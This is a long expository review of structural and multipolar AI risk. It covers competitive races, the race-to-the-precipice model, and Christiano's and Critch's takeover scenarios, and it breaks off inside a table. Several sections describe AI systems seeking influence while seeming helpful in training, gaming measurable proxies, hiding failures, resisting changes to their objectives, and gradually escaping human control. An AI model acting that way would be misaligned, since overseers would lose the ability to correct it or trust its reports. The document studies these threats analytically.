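But Dulac and colleagues also think that Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered only one engineering remedy, backup, which adds complexity. In 1966, the Fermi reactor in Michigan partially melted down after a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Engineers can also remove hazards, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. And they can guard against accidents without foreseeing each cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

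This reply seems right. If simpler and looser designs can usually do the same basic job, system accidents can be avoided by giving up some speed, efficiency or function. The problem then becomes whether anyone will accept that loss. Perrow observed that private companies increasingly ran risky systems under competitive demands to make them hotter, faster and bigger. A company that chooses a safer design may lose business to one that doesn't.

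### A thousand fish farms

The best-known statement of this problem among people who worry about AI is "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Alexander uses Moloch, the biblical god to whom parents sacrificed their children, as a name for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value. One of his examples comes from his *Non-Libertarian FAQ*, which he reposted in 2017.

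A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run, so if every farm uses one, each earns $700.

Then a farmer called Steve switches his filter off. He earns $999, and the others earn $699. They notice and begin to switch theirs off too. By the time 400 farms have done so, Steve earns $600, less than he earned when everyone filtered, and the farmers who still run filters earn $300. Steve now proposes a pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the rest earn $699, and the pact fails in the same way.

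A farmer who stops filtering gains $299 however many others filter, because he saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, while the other 999 farmers lose $1 each. Dividing the lake into private plots wouldn't help, since the waste drifts across the boundaries. Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and force everyone to filter.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and suggests that niceness would win if they were only 95% selfish. If that means a farmer values a neighbour's dollar at five cents, it would not be enough in the fish-farm case. He would gain $299 by switching off his filter, and would count the harm to his neighbours as only about $50. He would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents to keep the filter running for their sake. The objection is stronger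 against the idea that people can't enforce a pact without a king. If the other farmers refused to trade or drink with Mike, he might soon cooperate, and Alexander himself lists social codes, guilds and friendships among the things that keep people out of such traps.

He also thinks that markets usually protect some human values because companies need people. A coffee plantation has to pay enough to attract pickers, and it has to grow coffee that customers will drink. If a robot can pick the coffee more cheaply, the plantation no longer has to offer what pickers want.

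Alexander took this further in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to help humanity, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother wants a car to take her child to football practice. The company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program, and each change raises its profits. Later an automated fund owns the company, which now sells batteries only for lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If every company did the same, the economy could keep growing without serving anyone.

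Alexander doubted parts of this himself. A company that mines steel and a company that makes mining robots could in principle keep each other in business forever without a human customer. But people start the first companies and sell to other people, and he could not see why anyone would pay to set up a closed loop, so it would have to form by accident. A small accident of this kind has happened, when two pricing programs reacting to each other raised the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. That loop produced no goods and lasted only until people noticed it.

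The essay also stops being purely structural partway through. Alexander worried that once programs as capable as people ran the companies, they would pursue profit in ways nobody intended and outwit the regulators, which is the agent-based account. He did not expect this future, because he thought a superintelligence would probably arrive first.

### A race to build the first AI

The fish farmers lose money slowly and can see the lake getting dirtier. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that happens only once, in which the winner's carelessness can ruin everyone.

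In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability *c* at random, with every value between 0 and *µ* equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins without one. The enmity *e* ranges from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster).

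Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. Suppose there are two teams, with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and team A has drawn a capability of 0.8 and team B 0.6.

**Nobody knows any team's capability, including its own.** Suppose both teams start at a safety level of 0.9. If A lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.9 to A and losing is worth nothing, so A gains 0.009. A also loses 0.005, because the cut adds one percentage point of risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. A therefore cuts its precautions, and B does the same. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The general formula is *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is lower. A wins, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

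**Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. In this example that is half its capability, so A chooses 0.4 and B chooses 0.3. A wins by 0.4 to 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

**Both teams know both capabilities.** B can overtake A only if its safety level is more than 0.2 below A's. If A chose 0.5, B could win with a level just under 0.3, and would rather have a 30% chance of success than let A win. A therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.2, where B could overtake it only by taking no precautions and being certain to cause a disaster. A wins, and the chance of disaster is 80%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

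A's lead of 0.2 is smaller than average, which makes the last result worse than usual. The formulas give these average chances of disaster over all possible draws when *µ* = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

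More enmity raises the danger because a team loses more when a rival succeeds. The effect of extra teams is clearest when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities. A team's own carelessness harms it only if it wins, and each of five equal teams wins only a fifth of the time, so caution is worth less to it than it would be with fewer rivals. Information raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble that it would otherwise lack.

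These effects have exceptions. At an enmity of 0.5, the danger in the table is lower when teams know all the capabilities than when they know only their own. More teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

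The model is a purely structural account, because no team wants a disaster, the teams differ only in a random draw, and replacing them would change nothing. Its percentages depend on the assumptions that each unit of safety slows a team by the same amount and that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so they are not forecasts. An enmity of 1 is also hard to believe if the disaster would kill the team as well.

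The model leaves out much of what keeps real competitors in check. The teams race once, so neither can punish a rival for recklessness or earn a reputation for care. No regulator sets a minimum level of safety, nobody inspects the teams' precautions, and the teams can't make binding agreements. If a rule held both teams in the example to a safety level of 0.9, A would still win and the chance of disaster would fall to 10%. Both teams would want such a rule before they drew their capabilities, since each has an even chance of winning and its expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.45. Armstrong and colleagues recognise this, and suggest that teams build trust, merge or agree to leave the equilibrium. The difficulty, as with Mike, is that a team gains by breaking the agreement if nobody can check.

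### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

In the United States, such an agreement may also be illegal. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued all four in a federal court in California. They argue that the statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, which would make their subscriptions less valuable.

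The plaintiffs also cite a statement that senior employees of several AI companies signed in July. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). The race model describes the same pressure, but the plaintiffs treat the statement as an early sign of collusion.

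They do not object if a company slows down on its own, or if the companies ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object if the companies agree among themselves to slow down. But a company that slows down alone may lose the race, and asking for regulation works only if the government is willing to regulate. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

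Amodei had foreseen the legal problem. He wrote that the government did not have to join the companies' talks, but would have to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. The court will have to decide whether public replies to an essay can count as an agreement.

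The plaintiffs' worry is reasonable even if their case fails. Companies that agree to slow development could use safety as a cover for protecting their profits, and customers would struggle to tell the difference. A waiver would address this worry better if an independent party could see the agreement and check that the companies kept to it. This would also provide the verification missing from the race model, but the government would have to do more than Amodei asked for.

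## Structure as a third source of AI risk, 2018 to 2019

If the winning team in the race model caused a disaster, most people writing about AI risk in 2018 would have called it an accident. They usually divided the risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, someone uses AI to do harm, for example by faking a video of a politician. In an accident, a system does something nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Investigators who began with this division would look for the fault in the winner's system, and might never ask why all the teams had cut their precautions.

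In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed adding a third perspective, which they called structural, to those of accidents and misuse. They objected that people who use the first two tend to look only at the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed, and so propose remedies such as ethical guidelines, punishments or more careful engineers. These remedies make sense if changing one agent's behaviour would greatly reduce the danger, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe assumed that in many situations it would hardly help. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the snow.

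Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railways of 1914 as a historical example. Armies depended on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one well-known interpretation, this helped turn a crisis in which most governments thought they were defending themselves into a general war, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example only illustrates the kind of cause Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind.

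### Pressures on engineers, and pressures from AI

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask how existing incentives affect the way people build and use AI, and how AI in turn changes those incentives. They illustrate the first effect with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake and that engineers had switched off its emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

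More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures. We can't tell from a single crash how strong those pressures were, since one stubborn engineer might have saved the victim's life. To test the structural explanation, we would need to know whether engineers take such risks more often when their jobs and their company's prospects are less secure.

Legislators and courts can change these incentives within a country through regulation and liability, but no comparable authority exists between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". The United States would then accept a known risk of accidents for the same reason teams in the race model do.

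AI can also change the incentives. If it helps hackers more than network defenders, states will have more reason to break into one another's systems before a crisis starts. It could favour large companies over small ones, or make it cheaper to replace workers and collect personal data. None of this requires a malfunction or a malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe develop the example of nuclear deterrence most fully.

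### How a working system could make war likelier

A country with nuclear weapons deters an attack if its rivals expect enough of those weapons to survive a first strike for it to retaliate. This ability to retaliate, called a second-strike capability, depends partly on submarines and mobile missile launchers being hard to find. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes three workshops that the RAND Corporation held in 2017 on whether AI could undermine this capability.

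Suppose country A builds an AI system that finds country B's mobile launchers by combining data from many sensors. It works as its designers intended, and A wants it only for defence. Then a crisis begins, and each government has to decide whether to attack or wait.

Before A had the system, each country would have expected to lose 90 in a war it started and 100 in a war the other started. Neither loses anything in peace, so both prefer it. If B thinks there is a probability *p* that A is about to attack, its expected loss is 100*p* if it waits and 90 if it attacks. B therefore attacks only if it is more than 90% sure that A will. The same is true of A.

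The tracking system changes both calculations. If B waits and A strikes, B now loses most of its missiles as well as its cities, which raises its loss from 100 to, say, 150. B will therefore attack once it is more than 60% sure that A is about to (90/150). A could now destroy most of B's missiles on the ground, so it would lose only, say, 50 in a war it started. A will therefore attack once it is more than 50% sure that B is about to (50/100). Each government can work out that the other now needs less evidence before it attacks, which gives it a further reason to expect an attack.

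These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the danger can grow even when neither government wants a war and no machine has failed. Different leaders with the same weapons and fears would face the same choice. The war might involve no AI, unlike the "flash wars" that the researcher Andrew Critch later described, in which automated systems escalate too fast for people to stop them.

B could also respond without attacking. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), the RAND researchers thought such a country might reconsider the risks and rewards of building more nuclear weapons. Geist and Lohn add that the tracking system doesn't have to work to provoke a response, because B will act on what it believes A can do. They suggest that a nearly effective capability might be more dangerous than one that already works.

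The workshop participants disagreed about whether such tracking is possible. A group of mostly nuclear specialists thought AI could do it. Another group, which included an expert on AI systems that generate fake data, replied that most machine learning can be fooled and that states could use this to hide their launchers. That would reduce the danger only if B trusted its own deception, since a government unsure whether its decoys work may still be afraid to wait.

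Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that countries are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways if they are confident in their second-strike capability. If so, a tracking system could do further damage by frightening a rival into automating its own forces. Russia may already have begun to do this. In 2015 it revealed plans for a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would cross the ocean partly under its own control, and Geist and Lohn attribute the project to Russian fears about American targeting and missile defences.

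Automating early warning would be especially risky. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train an AI warning system on simulated attacks, because there have been hardly any real ones, and that officers who trusted the system too much might not question a false alarm the way Petrov did. But he also thinks that the danger could make governments more cautious, and that there is too little evidence to settle the question empirically. The deterrence case therefore describes a possible mechanism, but nobody has measured how likely it is.

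### Whether structural risk is a separate kind of risk

After Zwetsloot and Dafoe named the structural perspective, people began to treat "structural risks" as a third category and ask what share of all AI risk it made up. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) argues that this question makes little sense. It defines structural causes as incentives that make even competent and well-meaning actors more likely to do something harmful. Such incentives may contribute to any risk, including accidents and misuse. The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident and partly the result of bad incentives. We can instead ask how much incentives contributed to a particular risk, or how much changing them would help.

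They nevertheless find two overlapping groups of cases useful. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash. The second is risks that don't look like AI risks but that AI has contributed to by changing incentives, such as a nuclear war fought without AI. They add that anyone who wants a separate category can define it as the risks in which structural causes matter most, but that its boundaries will be vague. Kyle Kilian later attempted a fuller classification.

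In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger goes further and asks people to stop dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse. He argues that "accident" excuses developers by suggesting that nobody could have foreseen the harm, while "misuse" suggests that someone malicious wanted it. He expects something in between, in which somewhat selfish people risk catastrophe for a large personal benefit. He compares this to climate change and thinks that most existential risk from AI is structural.

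Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the word "accident" often implies that someone is to blame. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners were accidents, and people blame Boeing for them. Shah thought the word "structural" was the one that suggests nobody in particular was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

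Shah seems right about the word, and Young faced the same worry he has about "structural" when she explained Sandy's situation without blaming anyone. But Krueger's concern about remedies doesn't depend on the word. Punishing Boeing may make it more careful, but doesn't explain why a manufacturer would take such risks or show whether its competitors are under the same pressure. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, also defended the word "accident" but agreed that accident and misuse don't cover every case. If two countries' AI systems fought exactly as their generals wished and killed everyone in the crossfire, he would call that neither an accident nor misuse.

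A discussion under Clarke and Whittlestone's post introduced a finer scale of blame from law, which runs from intended harm through known side effects, recklessness (a known chance of harm) and negligence (a chance the person should have known about) to true accidents. Uber's engineers would probably count as reckless. This scale solves Krueger's problem with the word "accident", but it grades only individuals, so it doesn't show whether another engineer in the same position would have done the same. Clarke later wrote that the idea of structural risk mostly adds confusion, and that it is enough to remember that malice, incompetence and incentives can all contribute to a harm.

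Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), including Dafoe, still use the category in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe harms from AI. They distinguish misuse, misalignment (an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions), mistakes and structural risks, and stress that these overlap. Structural risks are harms that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. They leave these risks out of their plan because each may need its own remedy and many require norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone.

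This is a reasonable limit for a technical plan, but it shows the drawback of treating structure as a separate category. Shah and colleagues themselves warn that competitive pressure could lead to a race to the bottom on safety. If it did, companies would also take less care over misuse and misalignment, the two areas the plan does cover.

### Getting what we measure

A month after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published *What failure looks like* (2019). It gives two connected stories of how AI might go badly wrong without one malicious system suddenly seizing power. Both assume that developers have failed to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its developer or user wants.

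Part I begins with the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. A political campaign can try many messages on a voter and see which one wins his vote. It can't learn by trial and error whether voting for its candidate would help create the kind of society he wants, because no quick result would show that. Machine learning can try enormous numbers of strategies and keep whichever score best, so it helps more with the goals we can measure.

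Companies, police forces and governments will therefore use AI to pursue measurable stand-ins for what people care about. At first this will work. A police force that tries to reduce reported crime will probably prevent some crime. But as the methods improve, the easiest way to lower the figure may be to suppress complaints and hide failures. People will notice some of these problems and correct the measures. Eventually the system will become too complicated for them to judge, and they will have to find corrections by trial and error too, which again relies on what they can measure.

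In Christiano's scenario, people really are getting richer, so they disagree about whether anything is wrong. A state that stops using AI falls behind economically and militarily. He thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Human reasoning gradually loses its influence over the future, which he calls "going out with a whimper".

A critic can ask why people wouldn't fix this, as they have fixed many bad measures before. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, offers five reasons why the damage might become permanent:

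- Anyone who gives up the AI systems alone loses to competitors.
- People who profit from the systems resist regulation.
- Good figures make it unclear whether there is a problem.
- People come to depend on the systems and lose the skills to replace them.
- The AI systems themselves oppose changes that would lower their scores.

Clarke's historical cases give some support to this. CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime, affected officers' pay and promotion. In one year New York's reported crime was down by 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. The measure plainly no longer reflected the goal of reducing crime, but people found out. Clarke fears that an AI system doing the same would be harder to catch. Shah replied in a comment that current AI is easier to inspect than a human brain, so replacing individual officials might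 make little difference, though an AI system that replaced a whole institution probably would be harder to understand.

The colonisation of New Zealand is Clarke's closest parallel. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars between them. Each tribe had good reason to trade, but together they lost control of the country. This part of the explanation is structural, but the British also broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars to keep what they had gained, so the case supports a mixture of structural and agent-based causes. Shah, who liked the comparison, thought dependence on AI and opposition from AI were the main reasons to expect permanent damage.

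In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Ngo (2021) doubts that competition favours measurable goals as much as Christiano thinks. In a discussion of the post, he pointed out that a company that maximises revenue growth may go bankrupt, while one that seeks sustainable growth survives. Christiano answered that survival and long-term profit are measurable too. Ngo also asked why people couldn't keep working on alignment and replace bad systems with better ones. Christiano replied that AI could speed up change so much that they run out of time, or that they might try to replace the systems and fail. This reply is weakest if change is slow, since people would then have longer to learn from cases like CompStat.

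### Systems that seek influence

Part II is about what happens if training produces AI systems that want influence for themselves. Developers train a system by trying many variations and keeping those that perform well. A variation that wants influence and understands its situation will also perform well, because that gets people to rely on it. Developers can't distinguish it from a system that really wants to help by looking at scores alone. If they favour systems that seem nice, they also give it a reason to seem nice. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but found it very plausible that this would happen by default.

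In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a bang", AI systems that seek influence first gain it by being useful. Some may fail alarmingly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, but people may fix the small failures so well that they never get a serious warning. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster causes a few systems to misbehave, which disrupts others, and systems that had been cooperating to gain influence no longer have a reason to.

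Christiano compares the cascade to one of Perrow's system accidents. He thinks people can rebuild after an ordinary accident, but after this one they would face capable systems that seek to keep their influence and that people probably couldn't remove. Part II is therefore an agent-based account, since the catastrophe depends on the systems' goals. It also has a structural element, because selection favours influence-seekers whoever runs the training, and Christiano says that they could come from a whole economy of interacting systems as well as from a single laboratory.

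Part I is largely structural, because different companies and police forces that depended on the same measures would end up with much the same result, even if nobody wanted it. Writers on structural risk therefore tend to cite it alone. Clarke and Whittlestone list Part I among the risks with structural causes and leave out Part II. Part II would have seemed more familiar to readers who already knew Bostrom's argument about power-seeking. The two parts are also easy to cite separately because each has its own mechanism and ending.

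Reading Part I on its own, Ngo at first took it to be about narrow systems that are not agents. Christiano replied that he had not meant to draw that distinction, and confirmed that the systems in Part I also understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve goals. For him, the difference is that people get what they measure in Part I but not in Part II. Part I is non-agentic only in the sense that nobody aims at the outcome, as with the standing audience at the concert.

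He also presented both parts as results of failing to solve intent alignment, which leaves open whether solving it would prevent them. It should prevent Part II, since a system that really tries to do what its user wants is not seeking influence for itself. Clarke suspected that Part I could happen even if intent alignment were solved, but did not pursue the argument.

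## Processes that run whichever agents carry them out, 2020 to 2023

Andrew Critch, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, took up the possibility Clarke had left open, that AI systems might cause a disaster even if each did roughly what its user wanted. In November 2020 he encouraged researchers to study settings in which many people rely on many AI systems, but did not describe how such a setting could lead to human extinction. He told several stories of how this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" refers to a world with several centres of power.

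A robust agent-agnostic process tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and she hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is at the front chooses the route and those at the back follow, even if the people at the front change several times on the way. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, says it applies where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain an outcome better than particular agents do. He would look at whether a market has monopolies, unions and effective regulators before looking at any one firm.

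Critch concludes from the walk that if you want to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else. He suspects that, similarly, aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might not stop a harmful process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions for everyone.

The walkers all want dinner, but nobody wants the outcomes in Critch's stories, so something other than a shared wish has to keep the process on course. His answer is a control loop, which is feedback that corrects departures from a path, as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. If a company slows down to keep people in charge, faster rivals take its customers, and it has to speed up or shrink. Either way, the industry returns to its earlier pace. Critch counts races to the bottom on safety as one example and sees a similar idea in "Meditations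 on Moloch". He adds a focus on the loop and on the fact that different agents can carry out each step. He also points out that some of these processes are good, such as the routines that keep high-reliability organisations safe.

### The production web

In Critch's main story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning, and software companies turn it into a "management assistant". It reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies also negotiate fastest. Soon automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities, along with robot factories that can build almost anything, meet all of one another's needs. Critch calls this network a production web. Within a few years, machines replace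 nearly all its workers, who retire with generous packages.

At first people benefit. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

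This partly answers Alexander's doubt that anyone would pay to set up a closed loop of companies. In Critch's story, the loop forms without anyone setting it up, because each company prefers fast partners to slow ones, even though it sells to people for as long as that is worthwhile.

Critch then retells the story with different details. In the second version, software replaces engineers first and managers later. In the third, banks keep up by automating, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and prosper, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In the fourth, automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency spread within months. They give people free houses to prevent opposition, and by the second year are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

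The order of events, the pace and the actors vary, but in every version automation increases, human control declines, and the institutions that are supposed to keep track of the companies fall behind. Critch wrote all four versions, so their common ending shows what he means by robustness but isn't evidence that real economies behave this way. The third version comes closest to an argument, because it gives a reason why an obvious remedy would fail. That reason doesn't always apply, as Critch notes that competition has sometimes raised safety standards and probably works differently in different industries.

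### Flash wars

In Critch's shortest story, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it attacks. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, officers watch the systems' output and have public orders to retaliate if it shows an attack. In both versions, a system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. The versions differ in who decides to retaliate, but in both, the countries rely on deterring one enormous threat with another.

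This war starts only if something malfunctions, whereas a tracking system might provoke a war even when it works perfectly. Critch accepts that this war can also be called an "accident", and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. Less distrust between the countries, or a way to de-escalate, would also help. He adds that a slow war gives people more chances to make peace, although it could still end in extinction if each side reluctantly kept building more lethal robots.

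The two versions are less alike than Critch suggests. Petrov was in much the same position as the officers in Critch's story, and someone else might not have dismissed the alarm as he did. Whether a flash war happens can therefore depend on who is on duty, and without an officer there is one less chance to stop it.

### Two descriptions and their remedies

Critch thinks we could explain the production web destroying humanity, if it happened, in two ways. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents did it together, each playing a significant part and none being the main cause. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to produce gradually excluded people from control and then from existence. He thinks the two explanations are compatible, as chemical and biological descriptions of the human body are.

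The agent-focused explanation suggests giving every agent a strong preference against marginalising or killing people. The agent-agnostic one suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and giving companies more cooperative ways to deal with one another. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary, but he admits that nobody has worked out what level of pressure would be tolerable in a given industry.

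An invented example shows why it might matter how many firms a remedy reaches. Suppose that automating some step would be harmful in the long run, and that twenty firms each decide independently whether to automate it. Each firm declines with probability 0.9, but a single adopter starts the process because the others then have to follow. The chance that all twenty decline is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so the chance that the process starts is about 0.88.

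| Change | Probability that the process starts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| One firm is certain to decline | 0.86 |
| Ten firms are certain to decline | 0.65 |
| Eighteen firms are certain to decline | 0.19 |
| Pressure eases, and all twenty decline with probability 0.99 | 0.18 |

Making one firm perfectly responsible achieves almost nothing here. A small improvement in all twenty achieves slightly more than perfecting eighteen of them.

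But the example doesn't show that structural remedies are better than agent-focused ones. If engineers gave all twenty firms' AI systems better preferences, so that each firm declined with probability 0.99, the result would be the same 0.18. A tax or a law has the practical advantage that it can reach every firm at once.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that one adopter is enough. If it took five, the process would start only about 4% of the time without any remedy. The firms in the example also choose only once. If they faced the same choice every year, and each firm had a 0.99 chance of declining each time, there would still be a 0.87 chance that the process started within ten years. Easing the pressure would then mostly delay the process, unless people used the delay to remove the pressure or make the step harmless.

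### Where would an aligned company go wrong?

Paul Christiano replied to Critch in the comments under the post, asking at what point a company run by aligned AI would act against its shareholders. He wrote that such a company would automate, trade with other fast companies and produce a great deal, as in the story, but would do this to benefit its shareholders, who need to breathe. If oxygen ran short, its automated chief executive would work as hard to secure it as to secure electricity. Long before that, the executive would explain to the board where things were heading. Christiano suspected that the story depended on ordinary misalignment, since Critch had described the companies' true objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters produced by training.

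Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first meets the board regularly, which makes its decisions suit the board better. The board then sees that companies with fewer meetings move faster, and tells the chief executive to do without them. The chief executive warns that its decisions will become less well aligned, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they can't reach a deal, and antitrust law makes one harder to reach. The lawsuit over the AI companies' calls for a slowdown later illustrated this difficulty. Critch also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, since multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times leaves practically nothing, whereas 1 would stay 1.

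Christiano thought this chief executive was a plain case of misalignment, because alignment researchers are trying to prevent exactly this kind of AI system, one that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting ever further from what they really want. He and Critch were partly disagreeing about the word "alignment" here. Christiano would count the board's loss as a failure of alignment, and Critch would count it as a failure of bargaining that made the alignment worse.

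They also disagreed about how much a company would lose by looking after people. Christiano thought it would lose very little. He considered an investor who saves 95% of her income and spends the rest on living well, while investors on average save 99%. He estimated that her share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, her share would fall by only about a third. Either way, she would be thousands of times richer than when she started.

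Critch thought the disadvantage would be larger in the early years. People who wanted to keep their influence would find it easiest to copy or invest in companies that cared only about growth. Those companies could then cooperate easily because they shared one simple goal. Christiano asked for an example of this cooperation. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals to increase total output would lose business to them, so competition would remove companies that did this. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is true, but companies that served their shareholders could make the same agreement, so it gives the growth-focused companies no advantage.

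Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the race model, argued that governments would step in. A handful of powers control most of the world economy, and they have invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, these governments would hear about the danger in time and could force companies to slow down. Another commenter described a flash war in which mostly aligned systems that were bad at bargaining persuaded their leaders, in good faith, to make hair-trigger threats. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand over so much power to systems too incompetent to foresee the result.

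Critch put the chance of a fatal race to the bottom this century at 10% or more. In such a race, two or more cultures would each gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover from a single centre of power at no more than about 3%. By the end of the exchange, he described the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, which would take both better cooperation and better alignment to solve. Christiano broadly agreed, but still thought alignment research was the easiest way to make progress.

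The production web is therefore hard to sustain if AI systems reliably tell people the truth and the main governments can act together. Critch's strongest reply is the example of a board that knowingly gives up its meetings, which explains how people could end up with poorly aligned systems even if engineers knew how to build better ones, because the better ones would be slower.

### Harms with no one in charge

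Critch developed the production web further with Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms from AI by who is responsible for them. It uses a decision tree, a method borrowed from safety engineering, so that every possible harm falls under one of six types.

| Type | Who is responsible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No single group | Automated companies form a production web |
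| 2. Bigger than expected | Creators who expected no major effect | AI-written hate speech, meant for testing a filter, leaks onto the internet |
| 3. Worse than expected | Creators who expected a large and mostly good effect | An email assistant makes its users distrust one another |
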